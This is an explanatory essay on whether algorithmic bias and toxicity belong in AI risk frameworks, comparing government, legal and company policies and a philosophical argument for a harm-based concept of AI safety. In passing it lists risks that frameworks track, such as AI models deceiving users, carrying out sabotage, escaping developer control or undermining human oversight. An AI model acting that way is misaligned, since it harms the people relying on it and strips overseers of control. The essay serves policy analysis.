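# Whether algorithmic fairness and bias belong within AI risk frameworks

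## Fairness, bias, toxicity and risk: what the dispute is about

An AI risk framework sets out which harms from artificial intelligence an organisation must identify, measure and reduce, and who is responsible for doing so. Governments, standards bodies and AI developers have all written such frameworks. Some include discrimination and hateful outputs alongside biological weapons and the loss of human control over AI systems, while others cover only catastrophes. Which harms a framework covers affects which tests a developer has to run before releasing a model and which experts a government consults.

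The *International AI Safety Report* covered bias in 2025 but not in 2026. Governments set up this series of reviews of the evidence on advanced AI after their 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), had a section on bias between its sections on unreliable systems and on loss of control. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed the subject to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and noted in a footnote that they had dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts. They wrote that the new edition would complement other assessments of such concerns, including one by a United Nations scientific panel, and did not argue that bias had become rare or harmless.

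### Hazard, risk and threshold

In engineering, and in most AI policy, a risk is the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the voluntary AI framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, likewise defines risk by the probability of an event and the magnitude of its consequences. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them. An event with probability p that would do harm s has an expected harm of p × s, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand deaths counts the same as one certain death. Many people are reluctant to accept that equivalence. Safety engineers often rate likelihood and severity on separate scales and use both ratings to decide how urgent a problem is.

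A hazard is something that could cause harm, while risk also takes into account how likely and how severe that harm is. A wet floor is a hazard; the risk depends on how many people cross it and how hard they fall. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, complained that writers on AI use the two words interchangeably, and illustrated the difference with a biased language model. The hazard is that the model generates text encoding bias in ways that disproportionately harm or benefit different groups. Khlaaf rated its severity "critical", since incitement or discriminatory harm might injure several people physically or mentally, and its likelihood "occasional", between one in a thousand and one in ten. These ratings are informal illustrations rather than measurements. But they show that discrimination can be described in terms of severity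 and likelihood, as other risks are, so the definition of risk alone gives no reason to leave it out of a framework.

Risk rarely falls to zero, so somebody has to decide how much is tolerable. A risk threshold is the limit between acceptable and unacceptable risk. As Bengio and colleagues use the term, the threshold may be a number or a description, and crossing it triggers specific actions. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, point out that there is no universal standard of acceptable risk, and that what counts as acceptable varies by industry and application and depends partly on a value judgement.

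Fearnley and Habli also write that safety engineers have traditionally counted harms to human health, property and the environment. Being denied a job interview does not directly cause any of these. But the two authors class existential risk, the danger that AI ends human civilisation or permanently cripples it, as a late addition to the concept of safety too. It is therefore hard to exclude discrimination on the grounds that safety never used to include it without excluding existential risk as well.

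### A biased score and a hateful sentence

The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* defines bias as systematic errors in algorithmic systems that favour certain groups or worldviews, often with unfair results. Discrimination is the unfair treatment of people because of attributes such as race, gender, age or religion. Bias has many sources. A training set may leave a group out or faithfully record the choices of managers who discriminated. People who label the data may mark the speech of poorer people as unprofessional. A developer may train a system on one population and deploy it on another.

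Allocative harm is an unequal distribution of jobs, loans, care or liberty between groups, as when healthcare software underestimates the needs of patients from marginalised ethnic backgrounds. Representational harm occurs when a system's output demeans, stereotypes or leaves out a group, as when an image generator draws nearly all pilots as men and hairdressers as women. Toxic output is hateful, abusive or demeaning content. These categories only partly overlap. A racial slur is toxic and causes representational harm, but a stream of abuse at one user may have nothing to do with any group, and the stereotyped picture of a pilot isn't toxic.

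Take a single résumé-screening model that many employers use. It passes 50 per cent of applicants from one group on to a human recruiter, and 48 per cent of similarly qualified applicants from another. Nobody designed the gap. Lawyers call this kind of thing disparate impact: a practice neutral on its face that disadvantages a protected group, whatever the intention. (Equal pass rates are only one of several fairness metrics, statistical conditions for comparing how a system treats groups, and the metrics can conflict.)

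Suppose a hiring model rejects 52% of applicants from a disadvantaged group and 50% of applicants from another group. A rejected applicant from the disadvantaged group cannot tell whether this gap affected the decision. It probably did not, since 50 of every 52 rejections would still have occurred at the other group's rate. A single employer would also struggle to detect the gap. With 100 applicants from each group, chance alone routinely produces differences of seven percentage points, and a conventional statistical test needs nearly 10,000 applicants per group to detect a two-point gap reliably. But if the model processes five million applications a year from the disadvantaged group, the gap amounts to 100,000 extra rejections.

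Those figures are invented, but some research has found a similar pattern. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* cites research in which models for CV screening and news writing often favoured White women's names over Black women's names, and other results in which Hispanic or Black men fared worst. It calls the evidence on such combined effects of race and gender nascent and inconclusive.

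A chatbot that answers a user with a racial insult presents a different problem, because one transcript is enough to establish that it happened, without a comparison group. The user can see the harm and record it, and the developer can build a filter to catch the next one. Estimating how often it happens still takes many conversations, and people from different cultures will disagree about borderline cases. Stereotyping falls between the two. One picture of a male pilot doesn't show that an image generator seldom draws women, but a run of several hundred pictures does.

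So a framework with a single entry for "bias and toxicity" combines two different tasks. Developers can look for insults by reading their models' output. To find the two-point gap, someone has to know who applied and each applicant's group and qualifications, and in the screening example the employers hold most of that information.

### Accident, misuse and structure

Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large harm, which several laws define as a number of deaths or a monetary amount of damage. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) mention standard examples such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, autonomous warfare, and advanced systems whose goals conflict with human flourishing. The term describes the size of a harm, whatever its cause.

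*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) is a common starting point for classifying the causes of AI risk. Analysts at the time mostly sorted AI risks into misuse, where a person used a system unethically, in the clearest cases with malice, and accidents, where a system behaved in a way its makers did not intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a third category, structure. AI can change the incentives and the environment in which people act, so that harm follows even though every system works as designed and nobody means ill. They compare this to the European railways before 1914. The trains ran well, but interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation, which on one contested reading helped to bring on the First World War.

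Structural risk arises from how AI changes institutions and incentives, without any single accident or misuse causing it. One way to recognise it is to ask whether the level of risk would have stayed roughly the same if one person or company had behaved better.

Real cases tend to be mixtures. Zwetsloot and Dafoe discuss the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018, an accident with a good deal of market and career pressure behind it. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive car would look bad beside competitors' cars, at a time when they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive.

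The résumé screener can fit any of the three categories. If the developer trained it on skewed hiring records and never checked the results, the discrimination is an accident. Zwetsloot and Dafoe treat bias this way in their one mention of it, where "accidental algorithmic bias" is their example of a risk that a single company or country can sensibly tackle alone. According to Fearnley and Habli, a 2023 report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, also lists discriminatory hiring algorithms under accidental harms, alongside self-driving car crashes. If an employer adjusts the model to exclude a group, the discrimination is misuse.

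The structural reading starts from the number of employers. If an applicant tries ten firms and each uses its own independent screener with the same 48 per cent pass rate, the chance that all ten reject the applicant is 0.52 to the tenth power, or about 0.14 per cent. If all ten use one model and it scores the résumé the same way each time, the chance is 52 per cent. The disadvantaged group's extra chance of being rejected by all ten also grows, from about 0.05 percentage points with separate screeners to two points with the shared one. Actual hiring lies between these cases, since jobs and résumés vary. Still, one firm that drops the shared model does little for applicants whom the other nine keep rejecting.

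Critch and Russell (2023) give a darker, fictional version in *TASRA*, a taxonomy of societal-scale risks. Employers screen applicants with a free algorithm that predicts who is likely to be arrested. Innocent people who resemble past offenders cannot find work, and some turn to theft. The police use the same algorithm, and the new arrests feed back into its predictions. Critch and Russell place the story under "diffusion of responsibility", their category for harms in which no single institution is mainly responsible for the technology. They also count harms to individuals and groups as societal-scale once they are widespread enough. The story describes the mechanism that a structural account of hiring discrimination would need, though it is not evidence that any of this will happen.

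Other classifications put the same system elsewhere. Einarsson, Azzo and Hammond, in *Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence*, sort harms by victim and put biased hiring under harm to groups. They define harm to society as harm that falls on a large part of the population without singling anyone out, so a discriminatory screener would not count, no matter how many employers used it. But they also want to measure harm by its severity for each person together with the scale of the system, and they rank a tool that shuts a group out of a single company as less harmful than one that leads to unfair persecution. That lower ranking becomes less reassuring as more employers use the same screener, because the group is then shut out of more than one company. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) includes correlated bias across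 large numbers of people in its guidance on rating the magnitude of an impact.

The term "systemic risk" also causes confusion. Bengio and colleagues use it for risks from the widespread deployment of AI across society, which is close to the structural sense. In the European Union's AI Act, it means a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

### Three questions that people run together

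A dispute about whether fairness belongs in a risk framework may be about whether discrimination by AI is a serious harm, whether work on it belongs to the field called AI safety, or whether a particular document, given its triggers, should cover it.

How serious the harm is depends on facts, such as how large the gaps are and how many people they affect, and on how one adds up small losses. A gap of two percentage points in rejection rates may look trivial for any one applicant, but it may not when it adds up to 100,000 rejections.

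Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that the professional boundaries of AI safety shape what researchers read, whom they collaborate with and whom politicians treat as experts. In their view, AI safety covers all research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, including discrimination. Fearnley and Habli allow that fairness may be a matter of both safety and ethics, but they think some division between the two fields helps settle who is responsible for what.

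Neither answer determines what goes into a given document. One NIST framework covers fairness without calling it safety, listing "safe" and "fair" (with harmful biases managed) as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI. Someone could just as coherently regard research on bias as AI safety in the full sense and still leave it out of a frontier safety framework, which is a developer's published policy tying safeguards or release decisions to dangerous capabilities of its most advanced models. Such policies typically take an if-then form. For example, if tests suggest that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer adds protections before release. The résumé screener would never meet such a condition, because discriminating takes no advanced capability. Even a crude scoring formula can do it, and the damage depends mostly on who uses the screener and on whom.

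A developer could write another trigger, such as a maximum gap in pass rates, or a legislature could leave the matter to employment law. Two people who both regard those 100,000 rejections as a grave wrong may well choose differently because only one trusts the employment regulator to find the gap.

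## What current risk frameworks include and leave out

Most broad AI risk frameworks offer voluntary guidance, while most narrow ones help decide whether a developer may release a model or what safeguards the model needs first. This pattern has exceptions, and since early 2025 two prominent bodies have moved from a broad remit to a narrow one without gaining any power over releases.

### Broad frameworks

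NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is a voluntary guide for organisations of any size or sector that design, develop, deploy or use AI. More than 240 organisations contributed to it over 18 months, according to NIST's overview. NIST expects a trustworthy system to have seven characteristics, one of which is being "fair", with harmful biases managed. The others are validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; and privacy.

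NIST divides risk management into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. An employer applying them to the résumé screener would first make someone responsible for it, then work out which applicants it might disadvantage, compare pass rates between groups, and decide whether to keep the screener, change it or drop it. The framework sets no limit on the gap in pass rates, because NIST leaves the tolerable level of risk to each organisation. NIST advises organisations to halt development and deployment when a risk is unacceptable, for instance when severe harm is already occurring, but each organisation judges when it has reached that point. One employer could withdraw the screener over a two-point gap while another kept using it, and both would be following the framework.

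The fairness language in NIST's framework may not last. The White House AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST says a revision is in progress and still publishes the 2023 text. The instruction does not mention bias or discrimination, so its effect depends on how NIST interprets it. Some sentences in the executive summary look vulnerable, such as a warning that AI can worsen "inequitable or undesirable outcomes" and a statement that responsible AI should be equitable. NIST could keep the entry on harmful bias if it reads the instruction literally, but could remove it under a looser reading. Employers could still compare pass rates if the entry were removed, but those who use NIST's list to decide what to check would have less reason to do so.

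Lists as broad as NIST's are common. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a database hosted at MIT, compiles 777 risks from 43 existing classifications of AI risk and sorts them into seven domains. One domain, discrimination and toxicity, covers unfair discrimination, exposure to toxic content, and systems that work less well for some groups than for others. About seven in ten of the classifications mentioned a risk of this kind.

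That share shows that people who classify AI risks usually include discrimination. It is a poor measure of how serious discrimination is, because a document counts the same whether it gives bias one line or a whole chapter. The figure also depends on which classifications Slattery and colleagues collected, and listing a risk in a catalogue does not oblige anyone to act on it.

China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) covers biased and discriminatory algorithms, the misuse of AI to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the loss of human control over advanced systems. A national cybersecurity standards committee produced it under the direction of the country's internet regulator. Like NIST's framework, it is guidance, so developers do not break the law merely by departing from it, although China also has binding rules on some of the same subjects.

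### How developers choose risks

Developers of the most capable models list far fewer risks. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. OpenAI, one of the 12, explains in some detail how it decides which risks to include.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability of AI to speed up AI research. Each area has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" must have adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" must have them even while OpenAI is still developing it. To join the list, a capability has to create a risk that meets five criteria:

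- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new:** nobody could have brought about the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of about 2021.
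- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

The résumé screener does badly on the last three criteria. Even if the threshold for severity were $100 billion, which is below OpenAI's range, each of the 100,000 extra rejections in a year would have to cause a million dollars in economic damage. The actual damage would be far smaller, because someone else usually gets the job. OpenAI sets no time limit, however, so ten years of such screening would lower the required loss per rejection to $100,000. But harm that builds up this slowly has trouble meeting the fifth criterion, because it is not instantaneous and a court or an employer can in principle remedy some of it. The screener also has trouble with the "net new" test, because employers could already discriminate with software in 2021. Anyone who wants to include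 it would have to argue that the newer model makes possible a scale or cost of discrimination that older software did not.

A harm can fail these criteria and still be serious. OpenAI expects nuclear risks to be substantially more severe than radiological ones, yet it moved both to a second list of "research categories", which it studies without giving them High and Critical thresholds. It explains that much of the knowledge needed to build a nuclear weapon is classified, so a company cannot fully study the danger on its own. Some tracked capabilities, meanwhile, do not hurt people directly. OpenAI tracks self-improvement because AI research could suddenly accelerate too fast for the people overseeing it to keep up, with consequences that are hard to predict.

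OpenAI also removed persuasion from the tracked list in this version. It wrote that many of the problems with persuasive AI need society-wide solutions, and that the risks did not fit its criteria. In the same passage, it said it continues to study how to prevent bias in its products outside the framework. Developers also report some bias scores in system cards, the documents they publish alongside new models. OpenAI said it set the bar so high to give the most severe risks "attention commensurate with their magnitude", and that its other safety work deals with many lesser harms.

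Reaching a threshold can delay a developer's work and use up computing power. In August 2026 OpenAI had early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model at that level can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited this evidence and a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face as reasons for slowing down. OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. It also extended its monitoring, which used computing power equal to roughly 20 per cent of that used to run the monitored models. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first.

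OpenAI now plans to revise the framework to combine monitoring, alignment and security across training and release. These changes would make the framework stricter about dangers it already covers. OpenAI did not mention fairness among its reasons for the revision.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no comparable list of criteria. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for the most severe potential harms from advanced AI, and gives existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples. It then names four situations that call for stronger precautions:

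- AI can significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons of a known kind.
- AI can stand in for the rare experts needed to design new ones, with possible consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.
- People rely heavily on AI systems that could carry out sabotage and so raise the odds of a later global catastrophe.
- AI can automate or dramatically accelerate research in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power.

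The last of these is partly a structural risk, because the balance of power could shift even if every system worked as intended and nobody misused one. Anthropic's risk policy therefore covers more than accidents and attacks. Anthropic leaves other concerns to its Usage Policy, which sets rules for customers, and to its research on societal impacts. It says those concerns are important too, but it wants to keep the risk policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. The version described here, 3.4, took effect in July 2026 and was still the newest listed when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December.

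Crossing one of Anthropic's thresholds no longer simply means stopping. Under the first version of its policy, in 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused while others pressed ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also commits Anthropic to publishing risk reports that explain whether it believes the benefits of training or releasing its models justify the risks. These reports could in principle cover discrimination, but Anthropic has chosen to limit them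 to catastrophic risks.

In the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind selects risks by "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. The levels concern weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, the automation of AI research, and models that might undermine human control, but not discrimination or toxic output.

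Google DeepMind added manipulation to its risk framework five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own. DeepMind's entry covers only models that someone could use to change beliefs and behaviour on a large scale in high-stakes situations. Both companies say they are looking for severe harm from advanced capabilities, but they disagree about whether to include a danger that works through many small effects on many people. Discrimination also works this way, but it is harder to fit into a framework built on capability levels, because a more capable model is probably better at manipulation but does not necessarily discriminate more.

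### Catastrophic risk in California and New York

Company policies of this kind served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to GovAI. The two state laws cover very similar risks to those in the company policies.

SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident. The model must also have done one of several listed things:

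- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft in a human, without meaningful human oversight;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

California's thresholds are much lower than OpenAI's, and alone would not clearly exclude the résumé screener. If each of the 100,000 extra rejections cost the applicant a little over $10,000, the total would pass $1 billion. The other conditions do exclude it. A lost chance of a job is not damage to property in the ordinary sense. The rejections also come from millions of separate decisions by many employers, so it would be hard to call them a single incident. Even if the release of one flawed model counted as the incident, the screener would have done none of the things on the list.

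The New York legislature passed a bill in June 2025 that defined "critical harm" somewhat differently, as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damages to rights in money or property. The bill had no single-incident condition, but it required either a weapon of mass destruction or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it. Employment discrimination is ordinarily a civil matter, so this definition would also have excluded the screener. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California's law more closely, and the amendments aligned the two definitions.

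Neither state law requires developers to rewrite their own definitions. Anthropic addresses the statutory thresholds in separate compliance documents. OpenAI also has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for SB 53 and the EU code of practice on general-purpose models. OpenAI (2026) says it covers areas including cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI therefore handles manipulation in a document written for regulators, after finding that persuasion did not fit its own criteria. A company that leaves a harm out of its main safety policy may therefore cover it in another document. OpenAI does not name bias among the areas covered by its second document either.

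### Two bodies that narrowed their scope

The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* dropped bias when it narrowed its scope to emerging risks. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the report, wrote in the foreword that the change followed "extensive consultation". He argued that rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, as it is at the frontier of AI capabilities.

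Bengio and colleagues also appealed to the Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at the 2023 summit that led to the series. The signatories declared that particular safety risks arise at the frontier of AI, but they also recognised broader effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy. The declaration would have supported the wider scope used in 2025 just as well.

The new edition's "emerging" risks are not limited to catastrophic ones. It still has sections on scams and non-consensual intimate images, unreliable systems, jobs, and human autonomy. Covering jobs but not biased hiring can seem inconsistent, because an applicant rejected by a biased screening tool has also been harmed by AI in the labour market. One possible explanation is that more capable models can take over more kinds of work, while biased hiring needs no advanced capability. Bengio and colleagues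 do not make this comparison explicitly. One of the report's forewords also fits poorly with its narrower scope. In it, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, writes that AI safety is closely tied to inclusion for India and the Global South.

Britain narrowed the remit of its AI Safety Institute in February 2025. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February that it would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later, in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons committee on science and technology, Kyle (2025) said the institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech", which his department would deal with through other programmes. He cited the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of ways to reduce bias and discrimination, and work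 on AI assurance, which is meant to ensure that organisations adopt AI responsibly.

Kyle described the institute's new focus as serious risks with security implications. Some of these are potential catastrophes, such as chemical and biological weapons and the possibility that AI models themselves become a danger. The letter also included crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and announced a new criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office. A single fraud is no closer to a catastrophe than a single discriminatory rejection, so severity alone does not explain why the institute covers security and crime but not social harm. Kyle wrote that the change matched what the public expected of such an institute, but cited no evidence.

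Kyle, like Bengio and colleagues, pointed to others who would cover bias. The letter treated bias as a problem that still needed public money.

### Breadth and consequences

NIST's framework, the MIT repository and China's *Framework 2.0* all include discrimination, and none of them sets a fixed point at which a developer has to stop. OpenAI and Google DeepMind tie safeguards to specific capabilities and leave discrimination out. One likely reason is that adding a release condition can delay a product, as OpenAI found with Astra, whereas adding an item to a voluntary list requires little of anyone. A company that writes its own release conditions also has a commercial interest in having fewer of them.

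The pattern has enough exceptions that it is only a tendency. The *International AI Safety Report* and the British institute are narrow, and neither can block a release. SB 53 is narrow and binding, but it mainly requires developers to publish their plans, follow them and report serious incidents. Anthropic's policy is narrow, and since February 2026 it has relied more on published reasoning and less on automatic pauses.

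China has an exception of the opposite kind. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a technical standard from 2024, lists 31 risks that providers of public AI services should test for before launch, including content that discriminates on grounds such as ethnicity, sex, age and health, and content that the state considers subversive. Testers put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. Providers use such assessments when they register a service with the authorities. A limit on discriminatory speech can therefore be part of a numerical condition for release, although the same test also serves censorship. However, reading answers one by one would not reveal the résumé screener's two-point gap.

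| Framework | Purpose | Trigger | Bias and toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* | Voluntary guidance for any organisation | Each organisation sets its own limit | Harmful bias included; revision in progress |
| MIT *AI Risk Repository* | Catalogue of published risks | None | One of seven domains |
| China, *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* | National guidance | No fixed release condition | Bias and discrimination included |
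| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Safeguards for development and release | High or Critical capability | Left to other company work |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | Managing and reporting catastrophic risk | Four capability or usage thresholds | Not covered; other policies and research address other concerns |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025 version) | Safeguards for development and release | Critical capability levels | Not covered |
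| California SB 53 | Published safety plans and incident reports | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of a listed kind | Outside the definition |
| New York RAISE Act | Published safety plans and incident reports | Close to California's, as amended | Outside the definition |
| Bengio and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Evidence for governments | None | Bias covered in 2025, dropped in 2026 |
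| UK AI Security Institute | Testing and research | None that blocks a release | Bias left to other government programmes |

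## The case for including fairness: safety means preventing harm from AI

OpenAI studies bias in its products but keeps that work outside its main risk framework. The most developed argument against dividing the work this way comes from two philosophers, Harding and Kirk-Giannini, although they write about AI safety as a research field, not about company policy. On what they call the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Trying to close the résumé screener's two-point gap is therefore AI safety research, as is trying to stop a model from helping someone build a biological weapon.

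Many researchers already define AI safety roughly as preventing harm from AI, but often use the term more narrowly. Harding and Kirk-Giannini give the example of Wikipedia's entry, which begins with accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then adds that the field is particularly concerned with existential risk. Because usage is inconsistent, they ask instead which concept of AI safety it would be best to have, an approach philosophers call conceptual engineering.

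### The argument step by step

Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A good concept of AI safety should explain why the field's typical projects belong together, and using it should help to reduce harm from AI.
2. The aim of preventing harm explains what typical projects have in common. The aim of preventing catastrophes explains it less well.
3. A field that ranks projects by how much harm they would prevent will reduce harm more than a field that considers only catastrophes.
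4. The harm-based concept is therefore better than the catastrophe-only concept.
5. Biased AI systems harm people, so research on reducing bias belongs to AI safety.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini support the second step by pointing to the field's variety. It includes philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would tend to seek power, and software that detects unusual inputs to a model. These projects share no method, but both aim to reduce harm. Most technical work consists of experiments on existing models, and much of it would help against small harms as well as large ones. A definition limited to catastrophes would exclude some of this work for no good reason.

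Excluding fairness would also hide connections between harms. Harding and Kirk-Giannini write that the hate speech and the bomb-making instructions that language models produce both come from their training text. A developer who filters that text can look for both. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also mention a connection in testing. Watching what a model does may not reveal whether it is deceiving its users, and some kinds of discrimination likewise depend on how an algorithm reaches its decisions, not only on what it decides. Researchers who study the inner workings of models could help with both problems.

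The example of hate speech and bombs gives researchers a good reason to talk to each other. It is a weaker reason to treat the harms alike, because two hazards with the same source can differ greatly in how severe they are and how easy they are to detect. The example also fits toxic output better than allocative harm. The résumé screener, for instance, may have learned its gap from past hiring decisions, and a filter for offensive text would not remove it. Experiments are needed to determine how far biased and dangerous behaviour share causes.

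For the third step, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine research communities organised around different definitions. In a catastrophe-only community, projects on present or smaller harms automatically get lower priority, and politicians do not hear from the people who know most about those harms. Researchers who experiment on current models also have to argue that their results will carry over to future ones. Two teams might run similar experiments, but only the team that already thinks future catastrophes matter is likely to make that argument, so only its work counts as safety. They call this gatekeeping. They also worry about safetywashing, in which companies use talk of safety as cover. For example, a developer could speak gravely about future catastrophes while resisting effective regulation.

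Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude too quickly that every definition narrower than theirs would do worse. Several of their objections are to restricting the field to *future* systems, and defining AI safety as the prevention of severe harm from any system, present or future, would avoid those. That definition would cover experiments on current models and still leave out most hiring discrimination. They could reply that it also separates connected problems, but their case would then depend mainly on how strong those connections are.

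### Would the gravest risks still come first?

A natural worry is that a broader field would do less about catastrophes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophic risk would still come first wherever it prevents more harm than other work, but no longer automatically. They suspect that it often would not prevent more harm, though they offer no estimate.

Suppose a funder can fund only one of two projects. The first would prevent the screener's 100,000 extra rejections. The second would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills a billion people by one in a million, which would prevent 1,000 expected deaths. The second project comes first if one death is worse than 100 unfair rejections, as most people would say it is. If the second project lowered the chance by only one in a billion, it would prevent one expected death, and the funder would prefer it only if they thought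 one death was worse than 100,000 unfair rejections. A catastrophe-only field would never make this comparison, because it would not consider the hiring project. The comparison depends on numbers that nobody can measure, since no experiment can show that a project has changed the odds of a catastrophe by one in a billion.

The reply also assumes that researchers set priorities by merit. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe a harm-based community that ranks projects solely by their expected contribution to reducing harm, and given that stipulation, any other community must do worse. But real researchers also respond to what they can publish and what funders like. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves observe that technical work on existing systems is easier to do and to assess, which they take as a reason not to demand a link to future catastrophes. That ease could equally lead a broad field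 to neglect work on future systems even when that work deserves to come first.

This problem can be addressed without changing the definition of AI safety. A funder could reserve part of its budget for catastrophic risks and still count research on bias as AI safety. This would protect work that is hard to assess, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini have no reason to oppose it if it prevents more harm.

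### From a research field to a framework

Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that researchers who study social harms and those who study catastrophic harms should publish in the same venues and attend the same conferences. In their view, people who study toxic language should follow research on the inner workings of models, and people who study deception by AI should learn from social research on misinformation. They also argue that funders should accept proposals that don't mention existential risk, and that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

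Counting fairness research as safety research doesn't require a company to delay a model because of bias. The label mostly affects who reads and funds the research. A frontier safety framework, however, can stop a release, so a developer who adds hiring discrimination to one has to choose a fairness metric, a limit and a response. Even a merged fairness and safety team could test a model for both racial insults and weapons knowledge and apply different rules to the results.

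Harding and Kirk-Giannini's standard, whether something reduces harm, can also be applied to the framework. If the two-point gap comes from the model itself and thousands of employers are about to use that model, correcting it once before release may prevent more harm than thousands of separate audits. If the gap comes from how each employer sets up the screener, delaying the model would achieve little. So someone who accepts the whole argument about the field could favour a release condition for one biased model and oppose it for another.

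The argument is stronger against narrowing the bodies that advise governments. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want political discussions of AI safety to include researchers from both sides. The *International AI Safety Report* and the British institute help determine which evidence ministers see under the heading of safety. Other programmes can still pay for work on bias, as Kyle said they would in Britain, but ministers may hear about it from different people at different meetings.

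### Unfairness that is not harm

Harding and Kirk-Giannini concede that the harm-based conception leaves out part of what people mean by fairness. They write that questions about power and legitimacy do not fit naturally into the language of harm reduction. Proposals for accountability mostly aim at justice for people whom AI has already harmed. They also cite algorithmic recourse, research on how to explain a decision to the person it affected so that the person can understand and perhaps challenge it. Such an explanation may be valuable even if it prevents no future harm.

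An applicant whom the résumé screener rejects for good reasons may still object that the employer will not explain the decision, or that no private company should have so much influence over who gets work. Harding and Kirk-Giannini define AI safety in a way that excludes both objections, although they allow a single piece of work to belong to several fields. NIST's framework can cover the first objection more easily, because it lists accountability and transparency separately from safety.

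Discrimination itself is harder to explain in terms of harm. Suppose employers hire the same number of people whether or not the screener is biased. Closing the gap between groups then moves some rejections from one group to the other without changing the total, so someone who only counts rejections would conclude that the correction prevented no harm. To explain why the gap matters, a supporter of the harm-based conception has to add that unequal treatment is itself a harm, that a rejection does more harm to people who are already disadvantaged, or that the inequality leads to further damage later. All of these claims are plausible, but the second and third depend on evidence about particular labour markets. Harding and Kirk-Giannini do not choose among them, though they acknowledge that disputes over whether fairness can be measured affect whether research on it could ever count as harm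 reduction.

### What safety researchers have worked on

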